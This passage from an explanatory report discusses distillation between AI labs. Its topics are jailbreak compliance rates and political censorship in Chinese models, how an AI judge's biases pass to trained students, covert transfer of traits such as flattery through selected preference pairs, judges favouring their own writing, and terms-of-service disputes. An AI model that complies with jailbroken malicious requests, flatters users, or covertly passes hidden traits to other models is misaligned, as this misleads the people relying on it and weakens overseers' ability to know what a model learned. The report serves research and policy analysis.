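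CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on and GLM-5.2 with none, to match what the public would get from each. That is a sensible way to measure risk to the public, but it combines the effects of filters and trained refusals, so the gap in results does not show how well each lab trained its model to refuse. CAISI also warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, whatever the test results.

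GLM-5.2 is a poor test of the campaign that Anthropic described. Zhipu released the model on 16 June, and Anthropic counted Zhipu's exchanges over 17 days in June and July, so most of them probably came too late to affect it.

With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated R1, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models, according to NIST, the government standards institute that houses CAISI. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that safeguards do not carry over, but equally with DeepSeek having spent little effort on safety training, whether or not its data included a rival's answers.

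Separating these explanations would require training two versions of a model, one with a rival's answers and one without, then giving both the same safety training. Outsiders cannot do this for GLM or R1. Anthropic could run a similar experiment with Claude as the teacher, but its September report gives no refusal rates for the distilled model in its own research.

### Political censorship

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or redirect some political questions. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* summarises a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* that put 145 sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time, and the Western models 0% to 3%. When the Chinese models answered, they often disputed the question, left out important information or invented facts. A student model could copy any of these behaviours, and a filter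 that looked only for refusals would miss the others.

At least some of DeepSeek's censorship is in the weights, since CAISI still found it when testing downloaded copies of the models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that V3.1's answers agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points 12% of the time in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

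The difference between languages was larger for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On a later and broader set of questions, CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American lab training on Kimi's answers would therefore find little censorship to copy in English answers about code, but much more in Chinese answers about history.

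One reported case suggests that censorship can be lost in distillation. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A model "created, or distilled, from" it answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". This is only one question, and "created, or distilled, from" could mean either that the developers trained a different model on DeepSeek's answers or that they retrained DeepSeek's own weights. Retraining would show that later training can undo censorship, but not whether a new student picks it up. A better test would put the same questions, in Chinese and English, to a Llama model before and after training it on DeepSeek's answers.

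Censorship can also come from a teacher that does not censor. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives, which would mean it used a teacher to produce evasions, whereas Hartford deleted examples to remove a teacher's refusals. Anthropic did not say how many of the 150,000 exchanges in its February disclosure were of this kind, and it inferred that DeepSeek wanted them for training. DeepSeek could instead have used the alternatives as ready-made replies for a filter, in which case they would have stayed on its servers and out of its models' weights.

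## What passes when a rival's model only rates the answers

A lab can use a rival's model to grade its own model's answers without training on any of the rival's text. But training can still turn the judge's slight preference into a strong habit in the lab's model. Experiments show that some traits pass this way, though more weakly than when a lab trains on the rival's answers. The transfer is also less predictable when the judge gives only written verdicts, which is usually all a closed model can offer.

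### How a verdict becomes a habit

In preference training, a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, learns to give each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ that fits the judge's preference labels. The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores to the chance that one answer beats another:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible.

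The lab then trains the student to write answers that score well. Without some restraint, the student might drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so labs also penalise it for moving away from its starting point. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, give the usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

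Here $p$ is the student's distribution over answers, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its distribution before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has the same form as the loss in on-policy distillation, with the student's earlier self in place of the teacher. The best possible student under this objective is

$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $p$ and this "tilted" distribution, so it is largest when the two are the same.

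Suppose a judge prefers a hedged answer to an equally good plain one 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a hedged answer by $e^{0.41/0.1} = 1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that hedged in 20% of its answers before training (odds of 1 to 4) would hedge in about 94% afterward. With $\beta = 1$, it would hedge in only 27%. Even a judge that preferred hedging just 52% of the time would raise the rate to 36% at $\beta = 0.1$.

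Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum, and a reward model may miss part of a slight preference. But labels are cheap, and with 10,000 comparisons the random error in a 52% preference is only about half a percentage point.

Like on-policy distillation, grades mostly strengthen or weaken habits the student already has, because it can earn a reward only for answers it writes. Grades are a poor way to teach it new facts, and a student that never calls itself Claude will not start doing so just because Claude grades its answers.

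Some labs skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023. DPO rearranges the tilted formula to express the reward as $\beta \log(p(y)/p_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant, then substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The lab can then train the student directly on the labelled pairs.

### Whose taste the reward contains

When a model rates the answers, its preferences replace people's. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes an AI judge's reward as the true reward plus a bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers. The tilted formula divides both parts by the same $\beta$, so training amplifies the judge's bias along with its sound judgements. Still, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites results in which AI labels worked as well as human ones for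 summaries and dialogue, at much lower cost.

The reward model can add its own preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score possible replies to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and relationships.

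To check whether the labels were responsible, Christian and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same 77,000 preferences. The gap between them narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preferences or more. One-word answers are a narrow test of values, but the result matters for labs that build a reward model on another company's open model. Even if their own staff supply every label, the reward model will reflect both the staff's preferences and those inherited from the base model.

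### Experiments with scores and labels

The *Imprinting* study, which found that correct answers to science questions could pass on a teacher's attitude to risk, also tested whether scores alone could pass on a trait. Two student models wrote their own answers to 6,943 questions. Versions of Qwen3-32B with opposite attitudes to harm scored those answers by the probability they gave each word. One student, Granite, splits text into tokens differently from Qwen, so the researchers compared the two models' probabilities over the shortest stretches of text that began and ended at a token boundary in both models.

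The table shows how often each student avoided harm in the study's test scenarios. The figures for trained students are averages of three runs.

| Student | Before training | Scored by harm-accepting teacher | Scored by original teacher | Scored by cautious teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9% | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

The choice of scorer made a difference of 7.4 points in Qwen and 9.1 in Granite. When the students copied the teachers' text instead, the average gaps over three runs were 23.2 and 19.6 points. The gap from scoring was therefore about a third as large as the gap from copying in Qwen and a little under half as large in Granite, although the training settings also differed. In Qwen, the difference came almost entirely from the harm-accepting teacher. In Granite, even that teacher's scores left the student more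 cautious than before, so *Imprinting* provides better evidence that the scorer matters than that a student moves towards its scorer.

These scores also carried much more information than grades, since they covered every word. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, reduced the signal to one bit per pair of answers. A Qwen model with no special instructions wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, told to love cats, lions or pandas, judged them. The researchers measured how much the instruction raised the probability the judge gave to each sequence, then labelled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

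They trained one student on these labels with DPO and another on the same labels reversed, then asked both about their favourite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions. The student trained on the original labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the other student in 82% of the questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas. The panda result is about what one would expect if no preference had passed from the judge to the student.

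The result changed when the judge had to read two sequences and say which it preferred, as a rival's model would. The same comparison now gave 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Since 0% is as far from an even split as 100%, the judge's verdicts apparently made the student like cats less, though Magistrali and colleagues interpret the results as robustness to hidden transfer. A judge trained to love the animal, rather than just told to, gave higher figures for lions and pandas but still only 2% for cats. Written verdicts can evidently shift a student in ways that nobody could predict from the judge's preferences.

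In that study, the judge and student were also copies of the same model, which makes hidden transfer easier. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes a method that works across different models, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested it on an existing public set of preference pairs. The researchers instructed a teacher model to behave in a certain way, such as flattering users. For each pair, they measured how much the instruction increased the teacher's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, and they kept the pairs with the largest increase.

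The teacher only determined which pairs stayed in the data, without writing any answers or changing any labels. Yet every student trained on the selected pairs showed more of the trait than it had before, and more than after training on a random selection. This shows that choosing among other people's examples can be enough to pass on a trait. An ordinary quality filter would probably have a much smaller effect, because this method depends on the teacher's probabilities and deliberately selects for one trait.

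### Judges that favour familiar writing

A model used as a judge may favor its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. When two of these models judged pairs containing one summary from each, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. Differences in quality cannot explain that, because the two models cannot both have written the better summary.

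Panickssery and colleagues also found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. In one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. But the models' choices were also erratic, and reversing the order of the two summaries changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89%.

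Newer models still show the bias on open-ended work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. *MemoryCD* (2026) found that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave its own summaries of reviews the highest score. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) has a better control because it compares the judges with human raters. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured answers from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points more than the human labels justified, after the researchers subtracted the corresponding excess for unrelated judges.

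Models do not always favour their own family's answers when they act as judges. In *UXBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favoured their own families, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked Claude models down. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent favouritism, and GPT-5.4 ranked its own descriptions third of four. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of calls to software tools, which a program could also check. Overall, its errors favoured its own calls no more than other models' calls, though the study could not rule out favouritism in its judgments of whether the calls came in the right order. Judges may have less room for favouritism when there is a definite answer.

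If a lab trains on such a judge's verdicts, its student earns extra reward for answers that resemble the judge's writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether this pulls the student towards the judge in *Preference Leakage*. They trained pairs of students, one with help from GPT-4o and one with help from Google's Gemini 1.5, and had both models judge the results. They measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the two judges' average for that student, as a percentage of that average. For example, if GPT-4o gave its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave it 40%, the average would be 50% and GPT-4o's excess would be 20% of that.

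With Mistral 7B as the student, the excess was 23.6% after training on the judges' text. After training on human-written examples and then on the judges' written verdicts alone, it was a small 5.2%, the average of 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other. A control in which the students saw a few of the judges' answers as examples, without any training, gave −2.7%, so some of the 5.2% could be noise. Still, a positive excess is what one would expect if students learn to write what their judge likes, and here the judges and the student came from rival companies.

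The judges favoured their own students' answers even though they did little better than guessing when asked to identify them. In a separate test of students trained on the judges' text, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the excess for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Much of the favouritism therefore seems to be a response to familiar tone and layout.

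A lab that uses the same model to train and to test its own model will tend to overestimate its progress. Li and colleagues compared a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 with one based on human votes. The Vicuna models, which had learned from ChatGPT's conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher with GPT-4 as judge than in the human votes. With only three models, this evidence is suggestive at best.

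### The same rubric with different judges

Labs often give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to each question. A rubric narrows the judge's discretion, but the choice of judge still matters. Liu and colleagues trained the same small Qwen model on medical questions five times, using the same rubrics but a different judge each time. The table gives results for four of the judges on 1,000 test questions.

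| Judge during training | Average length of answers (characters) | Answers of 4,000 characters or more | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,610 | 4.2% | 0.266 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3,869 | 42.9% | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% | 0.317 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97.0% | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o mini, with a penalty for length | 1,815 | 0.2% | 0.314 |

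The students' answers grew much longer under every judge, and nearly tripled under gpt-oss-120b. This test cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, which probably explains part of that student's low score. GPT-4o mini also graded the final test, but its student did not score highest, so favouritism is not obvious here. With the length penalty, the student wrote less than half as much and scored slightly higher, which suggests that much of the extra text had raised the judge's ratings without improving the answers.

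Using several judges helps only if the lab combines their scores carefully. Averaging the scores of Gemini and DeepSeek produced a worse student than using DeepSeek's scores alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most produced a better student than using either judge alone.

Another option is to measure the judge's bias by comparing its ratings with a smaller set of human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes versions of preference training that correct for the measured difference, and reports better results than simply mixing human and AI labels. In Li and colleagues' tests, a correction based on held-out examples reduced GPT-4's errors in favour of its students from 17.8 points to 7.3. Changing the judge's instructions did not help.

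### Rival models as graders in practice

Open developers were using GPT-4 as a grader by 2023. The UltraFeedback dataset contains about 64,000 prompts, answers from many models, and GPT-4's ratings of those answers; *FairJudge* (2026) cites it as an example of large-scale AI feedback. Hugging Face used these ratings and DPO to train Zephyr, a small chat model based on Mistral 7B. Zephyr had already learned from conversations written by ChatGPT, so we can't tell from its behaviour what the ratings alone passed on. Anyone can download the dataset, so a developer can train on GPT-4's judgements without sending OpenAI a request.

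In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude, a closed model, for the same kind of work. It said DeepSeek had given Claude grading tasks with rubrics, which made it work as a reward model for reinforcement learning. If so, Claude's scores directly determined which of the DeepSeek model's answers training reinforced. That model could have acquired some of Claude's preferences about length, tone or caution, but only to the extent that the rubrics left these to Claude's judgment. Anthropic did not say how many of the 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek were grading tasks, or what the rubrics contained.

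Anthropic said in September that Xiaomi also had Claude judge the quality of some answers. In Zhipu's cybersecurity project, Claude mainly graded another American company's model, so a student trained on the best answers would copy that company's text, as selected by Claude. This resembles the experiments on selecting preference pairs, except that Zhipu presumably wanted correct solutions rather than a particular personality. On tasks with a clear right answer, Claude's preferences would have had little effect on the selection.

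None of this shows that Claude's grades changed the values of a DeepSeek, Xiaomi or Zhipu model. To find out, a researcher would have to train copies of one model with the same prompts and rubrics but different commercial judges, then test them for traits on which those judges differ. Liu and colleagues ran an experiment with this design, but measured accuracy and length, not values.

### When people compare a lab's answers with a rival's

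Labs also pay people to compare their model's answers with a rival's, as Google did with Gemini and Claude. How the lab uses these ratings determines how much its model inherits from the rival's.

If the lab applies DPO directly to the pairs, each win for the rival trains the lab's model to make the rival's answer more probable relative to its own, which is close to ordinary distillation. If the lab trains a reward model on the pairs, the lab's model need not be trained on any of the rival's text, but it is rewarded for the features that the rival's winning answers had in common. If the lab only uses the win rate to choose between finished versions of its own model, the rival influences only that choice.

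Comparisons can also push the lab's model away from the rival's. If the rival's model refuses a request and the raters prefer a response that answers it, the label counts against refusing. A lab could therefore collect thousands of comparisons with a cautious model and end up with a less cautious model of its own.

A student model trained to beat a rival may pick up the traits that are easiest to copy rather than the ones that made the rival's answers good. Suppose the rival usually wins and its answers tend to be both more accurate and longer. The labels alone do not separate accuracy from length, so a reward model may give credit for both. The student can add length far more easily than accuracy, and the goal of winning does not limit its answers to the rival's length.

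People seem less prone to this error than AI judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, most of the twelve judges favoured the longer answer more often than the human raters did. But a confident tone can mislead human raters, as it did the crowd workers who rated ChatGPT's imitators highly in Gudibande and colleagues' study. Training on such ratings would reward that tone.

Length is fairly easy to correct for, because a lab can measure it and either penalise it or compare only answers of similar length. Confidence is harder, because a confident tone is good when the answer is right. Unless raters know the subject or have time to check the facts, their preferences can't be used to train a model to sound confident only when it is right.

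## Where evaluation of a rival ends and training on it begins

Most people in the dispute accept that a lab may test a competitor's model. Elon Musk called validating one's own AI with other companies' models standard practice, and OpenAI and Google have described such comparisons as normal in the industry. But labs run these tests partly to improve their own models, and some ways of using the results amount to training on the rival's outputs. Few of the companies' terms of service address testing, so the boundary between testing and training depends largely on how one reads their bans on building competitors.

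### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, dated 17 June 2025, bar customers from accessing Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, still showed that date on its *Anthropic Commercial Terms* page in October 2026. The ban depends on the customer's purpose, and training is only one example. A lab that used Claude to write the software for a rival chatbot would break the rule even if none of Claude's text entered the chatbot's training data.

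OpenAI's business agreement of 1 May 2025 forbids customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products. It exempts models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer keeps them in-house. ConductAtlas (2026) records a newer version of the agreement, in effect since 1 January 2026. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the consumer terms that took effect on the same day, contain a similar ban without the exemption. They also forbid automated extraction of answers, so a lab may not run thousands of test prompts by script through an ordinary ChatGPT account.

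The exception for classifiers is hard to apply to reward models. A reward model sorts answers into better and worse, so it is arguably a classifier, and a lab could claim the right to train one on GPT's ratings and keep it in-house. But if the lab then used that reward model to train a competing chatbot, it could hardly deny that OpenAI's output had helped to develop the chatbot.

Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using the services to develop machine learning models of any kind. In an April 2025 copy of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, the ban covers only "models that compete with the Services". ConductAtlas' machine-written 2026 summary, *Gemini API Terms of Service*, still lists a ban on developing competing models.

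The terms for Grok have changed the most. xAI's *Terms of Service* of June 2025 restricted tools used to "benchmark any Services" and barred customers from using Grok to help develop a competing product without approval. By May 2026 xAI had also banned distilling its models' behaviour. xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, bars business customers from training any AI system on Grok's answers, even one that doesn't compete with Grok, unless their order form allows it. The general restrictions no longer mention competing products, though customers must also follow a separate acceptable use policy.

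The October agreement makes "performance information relating to the Services" confidential, so a customer who publishes Grok's score on a test might break it, even though the agreement does not mention benchmarking. The agreement exempts information the customer developed independently, but it is unclear whether that exemption covers the customer's own measurements of Grok.

Meta and DeepSeek have released models for anyone to download, under looser conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 4, from April 2025, lets developers train other models on Llama's outputs, but any such model they distribute must have a name that begins with "Llama". Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out, including Meta's largest rivals, need a separate licence from Meta. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and expressly invited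 developers to distil it. DeepSeek also let its API customers train on the model's answers.

| Company and version | Training on outputs | Building competing products | Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Forbidden for competing models without approval | Forbidden without approval | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, business, May 2025 | Forbidden for competing models, except in-house classifiers | Forbidden for models built with its outputs | Not mentioned |
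| OpenAI, consumer, January 2026 | Forbidden for competing models | Forbidden for models built with its outputs | Not mentioned, but no automated extraction |
| Google, Gemini API, April 2025 copy | Forbidden for competing models | Forbidden for models | Not mentioned in the clause on competing models |
| SpaceXSI, business, October 2026 | Forbidden for any AI system without permission | Not in the general restrictions | Not mentioned, but publishing results may breach confidentiality |
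| Meta, Llama 4, April 2025 | Allowed, with a condition on the name | Allowed, except that the largest companies need a licence | No restriction |
| DeepSeek, R1, January 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | No restriction |

If the terms don't mention benchmarking, a lab has no contractual promise that it may test the model, and how it uses the results could make the test a breach. Two disputes show how open this is to argument.

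### Gemini's contractors and Claude

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google was paying contractors to compare Gemini's answers with Claude's. According to Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic’s Claude to improve Gemini AI*, contractors had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide which answer was better, on criteria such as truthfulness and comprehensiveness. They began to notice references to Claude on the internal platform, and at least one answer included a statement that it came from Claude, made by Anthropic.

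The contractors also noticed that Claude was stricter than Gemini. Claude declined one prompt that Gemini answered with nudity and bondage, and a contractor flagged Gemini's answer as a serious violation. In another case, Claude refused to role-play a different AI assistant, according to Neowin's *Google won't answer if they got permission to train Gemini*.

Shira McNamara, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, said that the company compares models' outputs "as part of our evaluation process" and that any suggestion it had used Anthropic's models to train Gemini was inaccurate. Google, a major investor in Anthropic, would not say whether it had Anthropic's permission. Neowin nevertheless described Google as using Anthropic's models to train Gemini, which the evidence doesn't establish. The leaked messages show that contractors rated the answers, but not what Google did with the ratings.

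McNamara's broad denial, naturally read, also rules out training a reward model on the contractors' ratings. But The Decoder paraphrased it as a denial that Google used Claude to improve Gemini "directly", which would not rule out such a reward model. The denial would have been more useful if McNamara had specified where the ratings went.

The prompt that Claude declined shows why the line between evaluation and training is hard to draw. Suppose Google's staff saw the contractor's flag and taught Gemini to refuse similar requests. They would have corrected a breach of Google's own rules without copying any of Claude's answer. But the comparison with Claude could have helped them find the problem, and the fix would have made Gemini more like Claude.

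### OpenAI's access to Claude

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. Anthropic's spokesman, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5 (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). He called this a direct violation of Anthropic's terms.

OpenAI described its use of Claude as evaluation. WIRED, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation. WIRED's sources said the results helped OpenAI see how its own models behaved under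 similar conditions and "make adjustments as needed". Hannah Wong, OpenAI's communications chief, said that evaluating other companies' systems was industry standard, and that Anthropic's decision to revoke access was disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

The two companies may have been talking about different activities. Using Claude Code to write software for GPT-5 would count as helping to build a competitor, while testing how well Claude Code performs would count as benchmarking. Neither company mentioned training on Claude's answers in its statement, so the case doesn't fit the usual pattern of unauthorised distillation.

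Nulty also said that Anthropic would keep giving OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". So in practice Anthropic accepts a use that its terms don't mention. But a spokesman's promise is weaker protection than a contract clause, and it doesn't settle whether OpenAI may adjust its models after reading the results.

The companies had also agreed to test each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests. In OpenAI's tests of how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and made more errors.

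The two companies agreed to this evaluation, but it could still affect a model's traits. If OpenAI had concluded that its next model should admit uncertainty more often, and trained it on examples written by its own staff, the model would have moved towards Claude's behaviour without learning from Claude's text. That resembles what any company does after studying a competitor's product, and people wouldn't normally call it distillation.

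### One comparison and its possible uses

Suppose a lab collects a rival's answers to 100,000 prompts and records whether each is better or worse than its own model's answer. The lab can use this material in several ways, some of which pass far more information to its model than others. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, and a choice among $N$ options conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

If the lab only publishes a finished model's win rate, the comparison doesn't change the model. But if the lab uses win rates to choose among eight checkpoints, the comparison contributes at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information to the model it selects.

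The amount of information conveyed by a lab's choice of training data can vary widely. Choosing one of 16 ready-made data mixtures conveys at most 4 bits. If the lab instead keeps or drops each of 100,000 training examples according to how the rival performed on it, the limit is 100,000 bits. If it keeps exactly 10,000 of them, the limit is about 47,000 bits.

Training on the preference labels has the same limit of 100,000 bits, one per label. The real figure is usually lower because some verdicts are predictable. If the lab could already guess each verdict correctly 80% of the time, the labels would add about 0.72 bits each on average, or about 72,000 bits in total.

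For copied answers, a reasonable bound is the number of bits needed to record them with the help of the student's own predictions:

$$I \le -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log_2 p_S(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the rival's answer to prompt $x_i$. The sum is the ordinary training loss on copied answers, measured in bits, and the bound holds on average. If the 100,000 answers average 500 tokens and the student typically gives each token a probability of one half, each token adds about one bit. The total is then 50 million bits, 500 times the limit for the labels.

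| Use of the comparison | Most that can reach the model | Does a ban on training cover it? | Does a ban on development cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a score | Nothing | No | No |
| Choosing among 8 checkpoints | 3 bits | Probably not | Arguably |
| Keeping or dropping 100,000 examples | 100,000 bits | Arguably | Yes |
| Training on 100,000 preference labels | 100,000 bits | Yes, if the rival's model gave the verdicts | Yes |
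| Training on 100,000 copied answers | About 50 million bits | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns apply the plain wording of two kinds of clause. SpaceXSI bans training on outputs, while OpenAI bans using them to develop competing models. Read literally, OpenAI's clause covers choosing a checkpoint, since that is part of developing a model. If Anthropic's terms had used the same wording, they would also have covered the "adjustments" that OpenAI reportedly made after testing Claude. OpenAI presumably doesn't read its own clause so strictly, since it regards such tests as standard practice.

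These limits measure only how much information could pass. Much of the 50 million bits would concern the details of particular answers, while the 3 bits needed to choose among eight checkpoints can select a noticeably different model. If a trait follows a bell curve across the eight, the highest checkpoint will be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation of their refusal rates is 2 percentage points, choosing the most cautious checkpoint would raise refusals by about 2.8 points. The lab could then continue training from that checkpoint and choose again, so the effect could build up over many rounds. Labels can have an even larger effect per bit, because preference training can turn a judge's slight preference into a strong tendency in the model being trained.

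The lab's staff can also carry information from the rival's model to the lab's own. An engineer who reads a hundred of the rival's best answers may write better instructions for the lab's raters, and a calculation based on files would not count that influence.

### Tasks bought from data vendors

Labs buy many of their training tasks from outside companies, which makes the boundary harder to enforce. A vendor might use one lab's model to draft a problem, a second lab's model to write a solution, and several more to check that the problem is difficult. The buyer would receive a finished task and might not know which models the vendor had used.

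Checking how hard a task is for rival models is evaluation, but it also decides which tasks enter training. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions published in 2025, excluded questions that leading models from several labs could answer. A vendor can select training tasks in the same way. This tells the buyer something about what those models cannot do, but it passes on little of their style or values. Training on solutions written by a rival's model is different, because the model being trained learns from the rival's own answers.

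Some of the terms cover this arrangement. Anthropic forbids its customers to help anyone else use Claude to build a competitor, and SpaceXSI forbids its business customers to let a third party train on Grok's answers. A vendor that sells Claude's solutions to a competing lab would therefore seem to break Anthropic's terms, even if the buyer doesn't know where the solutions came from. Whether courts would enforce such terms is a separate question.

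To avoid the problem, a buyer could require the vendor to record which models it used for each task and for what. "Claude wrote the solution" and "Claude failed the problem" should be separate entries, because they affect the buyer's model very differently. A promise that the vendor has "all necessary rights" would not give the buyer this information.

### Rules for keeping them apart

A lab could have one team test rivals' models and another train its own, and allow only summaries to pass between them. Suppose the evaluation team sends a weekly report of win rates in 20 categories, each rounded to a whole percentage. Each figure has 101 possible values, so a report contains at most $20 \times \log_2 101$, or about 133 bits. A year of reports contains at most about 6,900 bits, well below the limit for 100,000 labels. This limit no longer holds if the reports include sample answers, which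 they often would, because a training team wants to see why its model lost. The rule is also hard to follow in a small lab where the same few people do both jobs.

Deleting the rival's answers after scoring them removes a training set that someone might use later, but it doesn't affect a reward model that the lab has already trained on the labels. Early deletion would also stop other researchers from checking a published result, and would destroy records that might clear the lab if the rival accused it of distillation. The lab could keep most of the benefit of deletion by storing the answers where no training program can read them and deleting them after a fixed period. An independent custodian could hold them if neither company trusts the other.

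Labs often test models on prompts that they never use in training, so that the model cannot have learned the answers. Holding back prompts does much less to prevent distillation, since a lab could hold back 1,000 and still train on a rival's answers to a million others. Preferences learned from one set of prompts also carry over to new ones.

If a lab uses the test results to choose a checkpoint, it should publish that checkpoint's score on a separate set of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a true win rate near 50%, the measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If eight checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would appear, on average, about 2.2 points better than it was.

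Written permission deals with the legal uncertainty most directly. Anthropic and SpaceXSI both provide for it in their terms, and the joint evaluation of 2025 shows that competitors can agree on it. The permission would need to specify what the lab may do with the results, because "evaluation" could mean anything from publishing a score to training a new reward model. But relying on permission lets companies veto tests of their own products, and a company with a weak or unsafe model has the most reason to refuse. A standing right to benchmark in the ordinary terms would avoid this, and Anthropic could create one by adding what Nulty told WIRED to its terms.

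The most workable boundary is probably between aggregate and individual results. A lab could publish its win rates against a rival and use them to choose checkpoints and decide which skills need work. It would need permission to train on the rival's answers or on verdicts from individual comparisons with the rival. An auditor could check much of this from records of the files used in each training run. The rival would still have some influence on the lab's model, especially over many rounds of selection, but a stricter rule would have to forbid engineers to learn anything from a competitor's product.

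## How much capability a lab gains from a rival's outputs

The accusers and their critics disagree about how much the accused Chinese labs have benefited from American models. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the labs' development strategy, not just a supplement, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. That claim is about the labs' reliance on distillation and doesn't measure how much their models improved. The White House had conceded in April that the copies do not fully match the originals, Defense One (2026) reported.

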